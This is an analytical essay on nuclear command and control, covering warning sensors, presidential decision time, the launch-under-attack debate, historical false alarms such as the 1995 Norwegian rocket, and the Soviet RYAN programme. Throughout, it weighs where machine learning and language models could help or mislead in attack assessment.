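# Why nuclear command and control is short of time, uncertain and dependent on sensor data, and what that means for using AI in it

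## What is nuclear command and control, and where could machine learning enter it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes sprawling US and Russian networks that date from the Cold War, a simpler and newer Chinese system, and compact Indian and Pakistani systems kept close to the political leadership.

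The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in orbit. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) notes that observers often call it a patchwork because the armed services added pieces over decades without a single design. The system must meet two competing demands. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, whatever the damage around them, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority.

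In *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, a master's thesis, US Navy lieutenant Falcone (2019) says that nuclear command and control is unusually hard because it is short of time, uncertain and dependent on data. Leaders may have only minutes to decide, with incomplete information about what is happening and why. They cannot go and look, so nearly everything they know about an attack in progress comes through sensors and computers. Falcone argues that machine learning, meaning software that engineers fit to example data instead of programming with explicit rules, could ease all three problems. His central claim is that it could reduce errors and give leaders more time to decide, provided that commanders understand its limits.

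### One signal, from satellite to weapon crew

Before an adversary launches a missile at the United States, there may be signs, such as mobile launchers leaving their garrisons. Strategic warning is notice of this kind, hours to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. Tactical warning is notice that missiles or aircraft are already on their way. Saltini and colleagues also count detecting a launch as strategic warning, so a claim about AI in "strategic warning" can refer to detecting either preparations or a launch.

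Tactical warning of a missile begins when the Space-Based Infrared System, a set of US satellites in high orbits, detects the missile's hot exhaust during the boost phase, while its engines burn. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, says detection happens within seconds of launch, while Cortino and Murphy say minutes. Once the missile rises above the horizon, ground radars track it independently. The United States has these radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland.

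This pairing of satellite and radar is called dual phenomenology. Two kinds of sensor that use different physics should both report an attack before anyone believes it, because whatever fools an infrared detector is unlikely to fool a radar at the same moment. It is less clear how strict the rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, describes the rule less strictly, saying that the two sources help provide the most credible assessment.

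The reports flow to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command. The Department of Defense divides the process there into four steps:

1. Surveillance: the sensors detect, identify and report an event.
2. Correlation: staff and computers combine the sensor reports with each other and with intelligence.
3. Warning: automated displays show the event, and staff speak to the sensor sites to check that the data are valid.
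4. Assessment: the NORAD commander judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress.

Attack assessment means judging what a warning signal represents, how large any attack is and where it is heading. In the official description, the commander combines sensor information with personal judgment, so on paper a human already makes this assessment. The assessment can produce a false positive, which is an alarm when there is no attack, or a false negative, which is no alarm when there is one.

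NORAD then passes the assessment to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference. The Congressional Research Service describes the next steps in a companion paper on launch authority. Military leaders explain the options, many of them in a book of prepared war plans that an aide carries in a satchel near the president. If time allows, the president can ask for a new plan from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. One option is launch under attack, firing after the sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. The president may also wait, and nobody else in the conference can veto the president's decision.

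To give the order, the president reads out codes from a personal identity card and transmits the choice to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. STRATCOM's operations centre can then send a formatted order, called an Emergency Action Message, to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so very-low-frequency transmitters on shore broadcast continuously to the submarines. If an attack destroys the ground stations, E-6B aircraft can relay the order, and can also launch the land-based missiles themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the military's doctrine for nuclear operations, requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Some weapons also have electronic locks that prevent arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

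### Seventy years of automation

Computers have been part of this chain almost from the start. In the early 1950s the United States began developing SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend against Soviet bombers. Sankaran puts its cost at about three times that of the Manhattan Project. Each of its 24 command centres used the fastest computers of the day to sort data from many radars, and the system then directed American and Canadian aircraft and missiles towards the intruders. Its stated purpose was to supplement the human mind and hand, which its planners considered fallible and slow. Roughly the same argument is made for AI today. Long-range missiles then made SAGE obsolete because they could destroy the centres long before any bomber arrived.

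Nuclear warning has long been automated, but machine learning is a new element. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile early warning relies on rule-based programs, which identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators to validate. They also say that security planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning people can follow, predict and verify.

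### Three ways to ask whether a track is a missile

Consider one task: a satellite has recorded a moving hot spot, and someone needs to know whether it is a missile.

A rule-based program applies conditions that an engineer wrote down. It reports a launch if a hot spot is brighter than a set value, stays that bright for a set number of seconds, and moves along a path that a rocket could follow. The same input always produces the same output, and an investigator can later find the exact line of code that caused an alarm. Falcone points out a weakness, which is that the program can handle only the situations its designers imagined. If a hot spot meets every condition for some unforeseen reason, the program will count it as a missile.

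A trained classifier has no such list. Engineers collect many recorded tracks and label each one as a missile test, space launch, forest fire or gas flare. The program uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn each track into a score between 0 and 1. A training procedure compares each score with the label and repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to reduce the error, until the scores fit the examples. In deep learning, now the dominant form, the program has many layers of these numbers, and training also determines which features of the raw data matter. The finished classifier may be just as repeatable as the rule-based program, but no line in it explains why a particular track scored 0.93.

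Someone must still choose the score at which the alarm sounds. A threshold of 0.5 will miss fewer missiles than a threshold of 0.99 but raise more false alarms. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but it doesn't remove the need to choose a threshold. It also matters whether the classifier is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about nine in ten of the tracks it scores at 0.9 are missiles. Calibration can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, for instance when an adversary fields a rocket motor that burns differently from any in the training data.

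A language model is also a trained program, but it is trained mainly to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing. An officer would give an ordinary one a written report of the track rather than the satellite's raw measurements, perhaps add intelligence summaries and the day's diplomatic messages, and ask whether this looks like an attack. The model would reply in prose, with reasons. Its advantage is that, unlike a track classifier, it can take in mixed material that nobody has prepared for it. However, its reasons may read equally well whether its conclusion is right or wrong, its answer can change with the wording of the question, and a phrase such as "90 per cent likely" is also generated text, which may not be a calibrated probability.

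The phrase "AI in nuclear command" obscures these differences, which greatly affect what a test could establish. An engineer can check a rule by reading it and a classifier by running it on labelled tracks, but the right test for a paragraph of advice is much harder to identify.

### Where learned software could enter the chain

Machine learning could enter at almost any link. The table follows the signal's path and ends with two jobs that support the whole chain.

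| Point on the chain | What happens there | What learned software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Programs pick possible launches out of raw infrared and radar data | Separate missile tracks from fires, flares and noise |
| Data fusion | Staff and computers match satellite reports, radar tracks and intelligence | Combine more sources, faster |
| Attack assessment | A commander judges whether an attack is in progress | Estimate the likelihood of attack, or tell warheads from decoys |
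| Response planning | Planners prepare options, and STRATCOM can draft new ones | Compare options and reorder targets as intelligence arrives |
| Communications | Several networks carry orders to the forces | Find working routes when jamming or damage closes others |
| Network defence | Staff watch for intruders | Flag unusual traffic |
| Maintenance | Crews keep old equipment running | Predict failures from past records |

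Saltini and colleagues expect the main uses to be in warning and in decision support, which is software that sorts, interprets or recommends while a person decides. They put targeting second. They also stress that the links depend on one another, so a tool that improves detection directly affects the options a president sees, and so do its mistakes. A fusion program that handles both satellite and radar data could weaken dual phenomenology, because one fault in the program might corrupt both checks at once (a common-cause failure).

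Falcone starts with sensor processing, which he considers one of the more natural short-term uses of machine learning. He argues that when a system keeps reporting missiles that are not there, operators examine each track less closely and are more likely to miss a real one. A classifier that removed the false tracks would therefore reduce false negatives as well as false positives. The mechanism is plausible, but Falcone himself describes the evidence for it as anecdotal, and his main support is an analogy with radiology, where trained classifiers help doctors find cancers in scans. Radiologists have large collections of scans with confirmed diagnoses, whereas there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack on the United States.

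Software cannot slow a missile, so any extra minutes for the president must come from speeding up the earlier steps of processing, fusion and assessment. Sankaran, writing in the same year, expected only incremental improvements in speed and quality there, because the existing system already automates so much. He proposed using AI at the assessment step to look for evidence that an alarm is false and present that case to decision-makers, who may feel great pressure to believe the alarm.

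Roughly a third of Falcone's thesis concerns what could go wrong. The training data may be poor, or an adversary may have tampered with them. Designers may give the software the wrong goal. For example, software told to maximise the ability to retaliate could plan strikes on military bases or on cities, when a president might want only one of these. Users may abandon a good system after seeing it make one mistake, or they may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Falcone still concludes that commanders must adopt the technology, but carefully.

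### What secrecy does to the evidence

Much of NC3 is secret, but the account of the chain above is fairly reliable because the Pentagon publishes the main steps and names many of the sensors. How well the parts work is disputed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff declared in 2020 that the system had no gaps that an adversary could exploit, while Cortino and Murphy call much of it antiquated and write that experts frequently question whether its communications would survive an attack. Outsiders do not have the test results that would settle the disagreement.

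Claims about where AI is already used, or soon will be, are weaker still. Saltini and colleagues say they inferred the functions of several subsystems from open documents. One example is a Navy data link that shares surveillance information between ships, aircraft and drones. The contractor's description does not mention AI, but they conclude from the technical specifications and general statements by STRATCOM that the next version will probably include it. They may well be right, but a forecast about procurement is not evidence of how the AI would perform.

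Falcone, a serving officer, also worked from open sources. He argues that data from real nuclear crises are extremely limited, but adds in a footnote that he cannot say whether more exist.

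## Why do leaders have only minutes to decide?

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that one fired from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. If the United States wants to launch its own missiles before the attack lands, every step from detection to launch has to fit into that time. The president has to decide in the time left after the other steps.

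The most detailed public timetable is in Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), which goes minute by minute through a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles. Blair was a launch officer for the Minuteman, the American silo-based missile, and later campaigned against keeping it ready for immediate launch. The table converts his timetable into durations and applies them also to a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight.

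| Step | Intercontinental missile (minutes) | Submarine missile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams assess it and report their confidence | 3 | 3 |
| Staff alert the president and connect advisers | 5 | 5 |
| STRATCOM's commander briefs the president | 1 | 1 |
| President proves identity, Pentagon sends the order | 3 | 3 |
| Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 2 | 2 |
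| Missiles leave their silos | 5 | 5 |
| **Total without the decision** | **20** | **20** |
| Time until the first warheads land | 27 to 30 | 15 |
| **Left for the decision** | **7 to 10** | **None (5 short)** |

The procedure takes 20 minutes, but a submarine-launched missile could arrive in 15. The procedure would have to be a quarter shorter to finish by then, and that would leave the president no time to think. If the missile arrived in ten minutes, the procedure would still have ten minutes to run.

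The president might still be able to act in the submarine case if the submarine missiles were heading for Washington and slower missiles from Russia were heading for the silos. The order would then only have to leave Washington by minute 15, because the crews could carry it out afterwards. That would leave about two minutes to decide, by Blair's figures. It might be four if STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska sent the order instead, as Blair expects it would if an attack disabled the Pentagon's war room.

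Estimates of how long the president would have to decide during an intercontinental attack vary. In The Japan Times (2017), Blair gave the president at most 10 minutes, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than 10. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best. Much of the gap may depend on whether the president waits for ground radars to confirm the attack. In Blair's timetable, the president starts deliberating at minute 10, but the radars may not detect the missiles until minute 15. A president who waited for them would have about two minutes left to give the order, which is close to Lewis's figure. The longer estimates therefore include several minutes in which only satellites may have reported an attack, which falls short of dual phenomenology (confirmation by two different types of sensor).

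These are reconstructions by well-informed outsiders, and nobody has timed the procedure in a real attack. The steps could also run late, because Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events.

### Where the deadline comes from

Distance and gravity determine how long the warheads take to arrive. The need to respond before they land comes from the weapons the United States has built and what it wants to be able to do with them.

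Congress asked for a study of presidential decision time in its defence legislation for 2019, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried it out. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, give three conditions that together create pressure to fire a weapon before it is lost:

1. There is warning that the weapon is under threat.
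2. Nobody can move it to safety.
3. The president can order its launch, and crews can carry out the order, before it is destroyed.

Silo-based missiles meet all three conditions. Bombers usually don't, because with enough warning they can take off without being committed to a strike. Submarines on patrol don't either, because an adversary cannot reliably find them and they can evade if threatened. In Blair's timetable, only the silo missiles have to be fired before the first Russian warheads land. American submarines begin firing after that, at minute 35, and bombers based in the United States release their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the attack begins.

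Submarines still need an order, however, and an attack could destroy the command posts that would send it. A president who expects to die in the attack, or to lose contact with the forces, has a reason to decide early even if every submarine is safe. Successors and airborne command posts weaken that reason, but how much depends on whether the president trusts them to work, so this deadline is less definite than the one for the silos.

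The other part of the deadline is a policy choice. According to War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, the United States adopted a launch-under-attack posture in 1979 because planners feared that a Soviet first strike would leave it unable to retaliate. Some writers call this posture "launch on warning". In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) writes that it requires early detection of the attack, a quick presidential decision, and rapid launch by the commanders of the deployed forces. If any of these is too slow, the warheads arrive while the missiles are still in their silos.

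Presidents do not have to launch under attack, though. They can instead "ride out" an attack, meaning absorb it and respond with whatever survives. Chambers and colleagues report that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack, and Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed this in 2022.

The pressure to decide quickly also depends on the size of the attack. If an attack threatened only a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of other missiles, plus its submarines and bombers, and little reason to hurry. Chambers and colleagues think the pressure would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, which they consider the least likely of the situations they studied. They think a president is more likely to face a nuclear decision after an adversary has used a few weapons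 in a regional war, and that decision could take hours or days.

Anyone who claims that AI would save time should therefore specify which decision it would speed up. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, as wanting to offer a president new options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. That would be a large gain in a regional war, but in an attack that would arrive within 30 minutes, the president would almost certainly choose from existing plans.

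### The debate over launch under attack

People have argued about launch on warning since before it was the official posture. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute at George Washington University, recounts that the physicist and government adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official under Reagan, attacked it in the Washington Post. After the Cold War, Blair became the most persistent critic of launch on warning.

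The main argument for keeping the option is deterrence. If Russian planners were sure that American missiles would stay in their silos, they could count on destroying most of them, along with the bomber bases and the submarines in port. They might hope that the United States, left with a smaller force, would give in. That plan looks much worse if the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. Chambers and colleagues add that a president with only minutes to respond is hard to predict, which should deter an attacker who hopes to control what happens next. The opening remarks at a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) credited forces at this level of readiness with having deterred a Soviet attack. That may be true, but we cannot tell from the absence of an attack which part of the American arsenal prevented it.

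The best reply is that US submarines would retaliate anyway. Chambers and colleagues themselves write that Russia would almost certainly fail to destroy a large portion of US forces unless it became dramatically better at tracking submarines. The silo missiles would make the retaliation bigger, but it would be devastating even without them.

A second argument for the option to launch early is that it avoids losing the silo missiles. But each missile now carries a single warhead, so riding out an attack would mean losing fewer warheads than when each carried several. Defenders of silos also point out that an attacker must aim at hundreds of targets spread over several thousand square miles. This is a fair argument for having silos, but it does little to support launching from them early, since the attacker has to use the warheads either way.

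Critics want to drop the option of a prompt launch because a president could start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm. Lewis notes that nobody could take back the order if the alarm proved false. The Congressional Research Service quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, describing the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and unsuited to debating the decision. Critics argue that without the option, the president would have to wait and would know within half an hour whether warheads were landing.

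Chambers and colleagues reply that the chance of a massive launch against no real threat is extremely low. Staff identified every past false missile warning before it reached a presidential decision, and if another came they would consider the political situation as well as the sensor data. Even a president who received a mistaken assessment could wait, and in most circumstances a massive launch would make no sense.

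I find this reply hard to reconcile with the deterrence argument. Launch under attack deters Russia only if Russian leaders believe a president might fire within minutes of a warning, but it is safe against false alarms only if a president almost certainly would not. A small chance of launch might be enough to deter, since the consequences would be so terrible, but that chance would also apply whenever a false alarm looked convincing. Presidents might behave differently in a crisis than in peacetime, which would help somewhat, although a crisis is also when a false alarm would be easiest to believe.

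Public evidence suggests that the option adds little deterrence as long as the submarines are safe. It would appear to add more if an adversary learned to find them or could reliably cut them off from their orders. Neither side has a good estimate of how much deterrence the option adds or how much risk it creates. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option, though they describe many of their own conclusions as subjective.

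### How a different posture could give leaders longer

The most direct proposal is to de-alert the missiles, which means making a physical change so that crews need hours or days to launch them. A false alarm would then be over long before anyone could fire. The main objection is that both sides would want to restore their missiles to alert in a crisis, and the faster side might be tempted to strike while the other was still exposed. Crews who no longer trained for daily readiness might also make more mistakes once the missiles were back on alert. A bipartisan commission rejected de-alerting in 2009, and the Obama administration did the same in its 2010 review of nuclear policy.

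The president could instead change the plans and leave the hardware alone. The missiles would stay ready, but the United States would plan not to fire them until an attack had landed. Nobody would have to restore anything in a crisis, so most of the objection about races would no longer apply. Chambers and colleagues object that a public promise would weaken deterrence and that an adversary might find out about a secret one. So the disagreement is about how much the option to fire before an attack lands adds to deterrence.

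Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack". The president would learn of the attack and choose a response, but order the military to carry it out at a set time later. This addresses the fear that the president will die before giving an order. It would also leave time to discover that an alarm was false, if the president or a successor could cancel the order before then. It would not save the silo missiles. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it, because of its effect on deterrence and on allies who rely on American protection.

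Other proposals make the forces harder to destroy, so that waiting is less risky. Mobile launchers would protect the land-based missiles the most. The Obama administration considered them as a way to increase decision time but chose to replace the Minuteman with another silo-based missile, and Chambers and colleagues mention cost, disruption and political resistance as obstacles. In a crisis, the United States can already send more submarines to sea and return bombers to alert. One of the study's main recommendations is more resilient communications, which would reduce the pressure on a president who fears losing contact with the forces.

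Better sensors would help much less. In Blair's timetable, satellites detect the launch within a minute, so even instant detection would save no more than a minute. Chambers and colleagues likewise expect a perfect detection system to gain only seconds or minutes in a large attack. They see more promise in strategic warning, because advisers who already know that a crisis is turning nuclear can discuss the options before any missile is launched. Even if AI could shorten the assessment and the conference, those steps and the briefing take only nine minutes in total in Blair's timetable.

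Chambers and colleagues also want presidents and their advisers to rehearse the decision, which senior officials have mostly neglected to do since the Cold War. An adviser who has to ask what the options mean uses up the president's time. Rehearsing wouldn't extend the deadline, but it is much cheaper than a new missile and requires no agreement with Russia.

### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

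Russia faces a similar problem. The National Security Archive reports that the Soviet Union adopted the same launch posture during the Cold War and that Russia kept it afterwards. Russia also relies heavily on land-based missiles, so it has more to lose by waiting. In peacetime it keeps most of its mobile missiles in garrison and most of its missile submarines in port. Chambers and colleagues take this as a sign that Russia doesn't much fear a surprise attack. That seems right, but the practice would also leave Russia with fewer safe weapons after a surprise attack, which gives it more reason to act on a warning. According to the same study, Russia has shown little interest in joint de-alerting.

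After decades of relying on a small force meant to survive an attack, China is moving towards the American and Russian position of being able to launch under attack. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) summarises the Pentagon's latest claims that China has put missiles in about 100 silos at new fields in its north-west and, in December 2024, test-launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. The Pentagon says China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", its name for a Chinese launch under attack. According to the same Pentagon report, Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes (Erickson, 2025). These times are close to Blair's figures for the American system.

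China has not confirmed this. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeats its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and says China is improving its early warning and rapid response. The two are compatible, because China could fire after receiving warning of an attack but before the warheads arrived. It would then be keeping its promise only if the warning was correct. The new silos also put China under the same pressure as the United States, because it cannot move those missiles out of the way.

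Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that China is putting speed ahead of safeguards. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was missing a real attack, while American military analysts were more concerned about false alarms. They also cite official praise for a weapons researcher who removed security measures that slowed down command and control. They think China probably has no strict rule of dual phenomenology. Some Chinese analysts hope that AI will filter out false alarms and give leaders more time. Most of this evidence comes from journals and public statements, which might not reveal a secret safeguard, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot be very confident.

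India and Pakistan have far less time. Islamabad and New Delhi are just under 700 kilometres apart. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile on the lowest-energy path takes about √(2R/g) to cover a distance R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For this distance, that is a little over six minutes, or perhaps seven with the powered climb. In Blair's timetable, ten minutes pass before the American president has been briefed.

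Launch under attack is therefore impossible between the two capitals under any procedure like the American one. Both countries also place nuclear decisions under councils led by their prime ministers, and a council is harder to assemble in seven minutes than a single president is to reach. Neither government could expect to deliberate during the missile's flight, so each would have to decide beforehand, delegate the decision, or wait and respond with what survived. Saltini and colleagues warn that such compact command systems may have single points of failure. Losing leaders or communications is therefore probably a more urgent problem for both countries than losing any particular missile.

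### Hypersonic and low-flying weapons

A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to high altitude, separates, and then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere towards its target. Long-range ballistic warheads already travel at hypersonic speed, so the important difference is the glider's path. It flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars detect it later, and it can turn, which makes its target harder to predict. Satellites can still detect the rocket that launches it.

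Cruise missiles are slower but harder to detect. They fly low under their own power and give off far less heat than a rocket. In Blair's timetable, stealthy cruise missiles fired by Russian submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that American radars and satellites were poorly placed to follow either kind of weapon, and that a system able to do so was many years away. Many of these weapons can also carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a leader may not know whether an attack is nuclear even when it is clearly detected.

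A glider might delay confirmation of an attack, leaving the president fewer minutes to decide. If nobody detects a cruise missile, the president can't launch under attack, because the first sign of the attack is the explosion. The obvious use for such a missile is to kill the leadership, perhaps just before a larger attack, and fear of this could push a president to act on weaker evidence.

Gliders and cruise missiles don't threaten a submarine that the attacker cannot find, and they don't shorten the flight of an ordinary intercontinental missile. An attacker who wanted to disarm the United States would still have to destroy hundreds of silos, which would be hard to do unnoticed. Chambers and colleagues think that better tracking of gliders and cruise missiles would help mainly by giving the president a few more minutes to get away from the target.

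## What can warning sensors not tell a leader?

Warning sensors measure heat, position and speed. A president with a few minutes to decide needs to know whether an object is really there, what it is, where it is going and why someone launched it. More sensor data makes it much easier to confirm that the object is there and helps up to a point in identifying it and where it is going, but it reveals very little about why someone launched it.

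The Russian-forces specialist Podvig (2006) warns in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that a false alarm or a misreading of what the warning system reports could lead to an accidental launch. A faulty component or a glint of sunlight can cause a false alarm, but a misreading can happen even when every sensor is working perfectly.

### How far more data helps

Suppose a radar's estimate of an object's position is typically wrong by one kilometre, and the errors in separate readings are independent. Averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n, so 100 readings reduce it to about 100 metres. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the readings share, which is one reason to check satellite data against radar data.

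Extra readings help to identify an object only if the possible explanations predict different readings. A space launch and a missile attack may look alike at first, but their paths soon diverge. Other cases stay ambiguous, such as the Korean airliner that Soviet forces detected and shot down in September 1983. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer report in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German intelligence files with commentary, that Soviet intelligence had been unable to establish whether the aircraft was military or civilian.

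A missile's destination is also hard to estimate while its engines are still burning, because the landing point depends on its speed when they stop. A missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres on the lowest-energy path needs a speed of about 7.2 kilometres per second at that moment, if we ignore air resistance and the Earth's rotation. Each extra metre per second carries the warhead about 6 kilometres further, so a 1 per cent error in the estimated speed moves the predicted landing point by more than 400 kilometres. Near the end of the burn, a missile accelerating at four times gravity gains about 40 metres per second every second, so one more second of thrust adds about 240 kilometres to its range.

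Once a missile's engines stop, radar tracking quickly narrows the estimate of where it will land, because an unpowered object follows a predictable path. However, a missile with several warheads may release them towards different targets, and a glider can turn. In the first minutes, a president may therefore not know whether an attack is heading for the silos or the capital, and the pressure to launch early depends heavily on the target.

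### Nuclear or conventional?

Some missiles, such as China's DF-26 and Russia's Iskander, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If the two versions have the same motor, shape and weight, their exhaust is equally hot and they fly the same path. A nuclear warhead emits some radiation, but far too little for a satellite or a distant radar station to detect. Even if sensors tracked such a missile perfectly, the people operating them would not know which kind of warhead it carried.

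Machine learning cannot overcome this, because a classifier can only use differences present in its input. It might learn that a certain base usually fires conventional missiles, but that is a guess based on past behavior, and an adversary can change what it fires from that base.

Better evidence would have to come from before the launch, for example from someone who saw crews collecting nuclear warheads. The KGB checklist *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) includes removing nuclear weapons from storage and distributing them to units. Such sightings can also mislead. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a declassified review of American intelligence, reports that during a NATO exercise in 1983 some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

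Identification also depends on what each side believes about the other's weapons. The United States gave the range of its Pershing II missile as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases in West Germany. According to the board, Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 kilometres. An officer who believed the higher figure could have mistaken a Pershing launch for an attack on the Soviet leadership, even though the missile could not reach Moscow.

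### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected what looked like a four-stage missile. Its altitude and distance closely matched those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

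Even a single missile could look like the start of a nuclear war to Russian planners, who had considered that a larger attack might begin with one. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains that the trajectory that day suggested a warhead meant to explode high in the atmosphere. This could blind Russian radars just before a much larger attack.

Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch about a month beforehand, and the scientists had informed more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the message never reached the radar operators. One of the Russian accounts in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) adds that the notice gave the launch site but not the time, because the scientists were waiting for suitable weather.

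Continued tracking resolved the alarm, by most accounts within minutes. An officer later told the newspaper Izvestia that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island far from any Russian target, and that no extraordinary action was necessary.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. President Yeltsin said that he used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his military chiefs. The former CIA official Peter Pry called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. The American author Joseph Cirincione wrote that senior officers were believed to have advised Yeltsin to launch. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agrees that the alert reached the briefcase automatically but says it reportedly never reached the missile crews.

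Podvig has become more sceptical over time. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005), he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone to the top of the chain of command, though Russia had never officially disclosed the details. In a 2020 interview with Russia Matters, he thought it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin and found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He said that Russia would not launch anything in response to one missile, and that its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory. If so, Russian practice is more cautious than the launch posture it inherited from the Soviet Union.

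Russian officials had reasons to exaggerate the incident. The war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look weak, and a Russian newspaper suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his arsenal. The services running the warning system were also resisting a takeover by the missile forces, so a dramatic alarm was useful to them. These motives don't prove that the briefcase story is false, but they make Yeltsin's own statement weak evidence for it. The detection, the resemblance to a Trident and the lost notice are much better established.

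The radar had measured a real rocket, so a more sensitive radar would not have prevented the alarm. A classifier trained on missile tests might have made the same mistake as the operators. A simple program that compared new tracks with a list of announced launches would have been more useful, if someone had entered Norway's launch notice. The Jamestown Foundation reported that when Norway launched another research rocket in January 1999, a Russian spokesman said matter-of-factly that the sensors had detected it and that it posed no threat.

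### RYAN and the search for signs of war

Strategic warning has to come before there is any missile to track. It relies on observing preparations that may have several explanations, so most of the uncertainty is about intent.

The Soviet Union had strong reasons to want such warning. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that, by Soviet calculations, the arrival of Pershing II missiles in Europe in late 1983 would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. To get warning of an attack, the KGB set up RYAN, a programme named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". KGB leaders announced it at a secret conference in May 1981.

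The evidence suggests that RYAN was two related efforts, a computer model of relative power and a checklist for intelligence officers. Writers often describe it instead as a computer that calculated the chance of a Western first strike from a list of indicators.

The board's account of the model draws on intelligence reporting. The model contained about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, economic and political factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. It set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB considered a score of 60 safe, 70 desirable and 40 the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

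The score measured Soviet power relative to American power. KGB analysts treated a fall in the score as a warning because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. A bad year for the Soviet economy would lower the score even if the United States changed nothing, because the data included the Soviet state budget, labour pool and currency reserves. Analysts would then conclude that an American attack had become more likely. Nothing in the model's data could show that their assumption was wrong.

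The KGB's checklist of attack indicators gives no estimate of how often each one occurs in an ordinary year. This matters because an indicator is evidence of an attack only if it is more likely to appear before an attack than at other times. Schaefer and colleagues count 292 indicators in the full catalogue. The KGB told its officers to look for crowded parking at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, officials leaving dinners early, blood-donation campaigns and the mass slaughter of livestock.

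Every item on the list also counted as a sign of attack, so an officer could tick more or fewer boxes but had none to tick for evidence of peace. The signs included more anti-Soviet propaganda and fewer meetings between the president and the press. They also included museums closing for repairs and troops going on exercise, because the repairs or the exercise might be a pretext.

The indicators were not independent either. A hostage crisis, for example, could fill the White House car park, cancel officials' holidays and keep the lights on at the Pentagon on the same night. Suppose that ten signs are each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. If they were independent, seeing all ten would multiply the odds of an attack by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. But if one event caused all ten, seeing them would only about double the odds.

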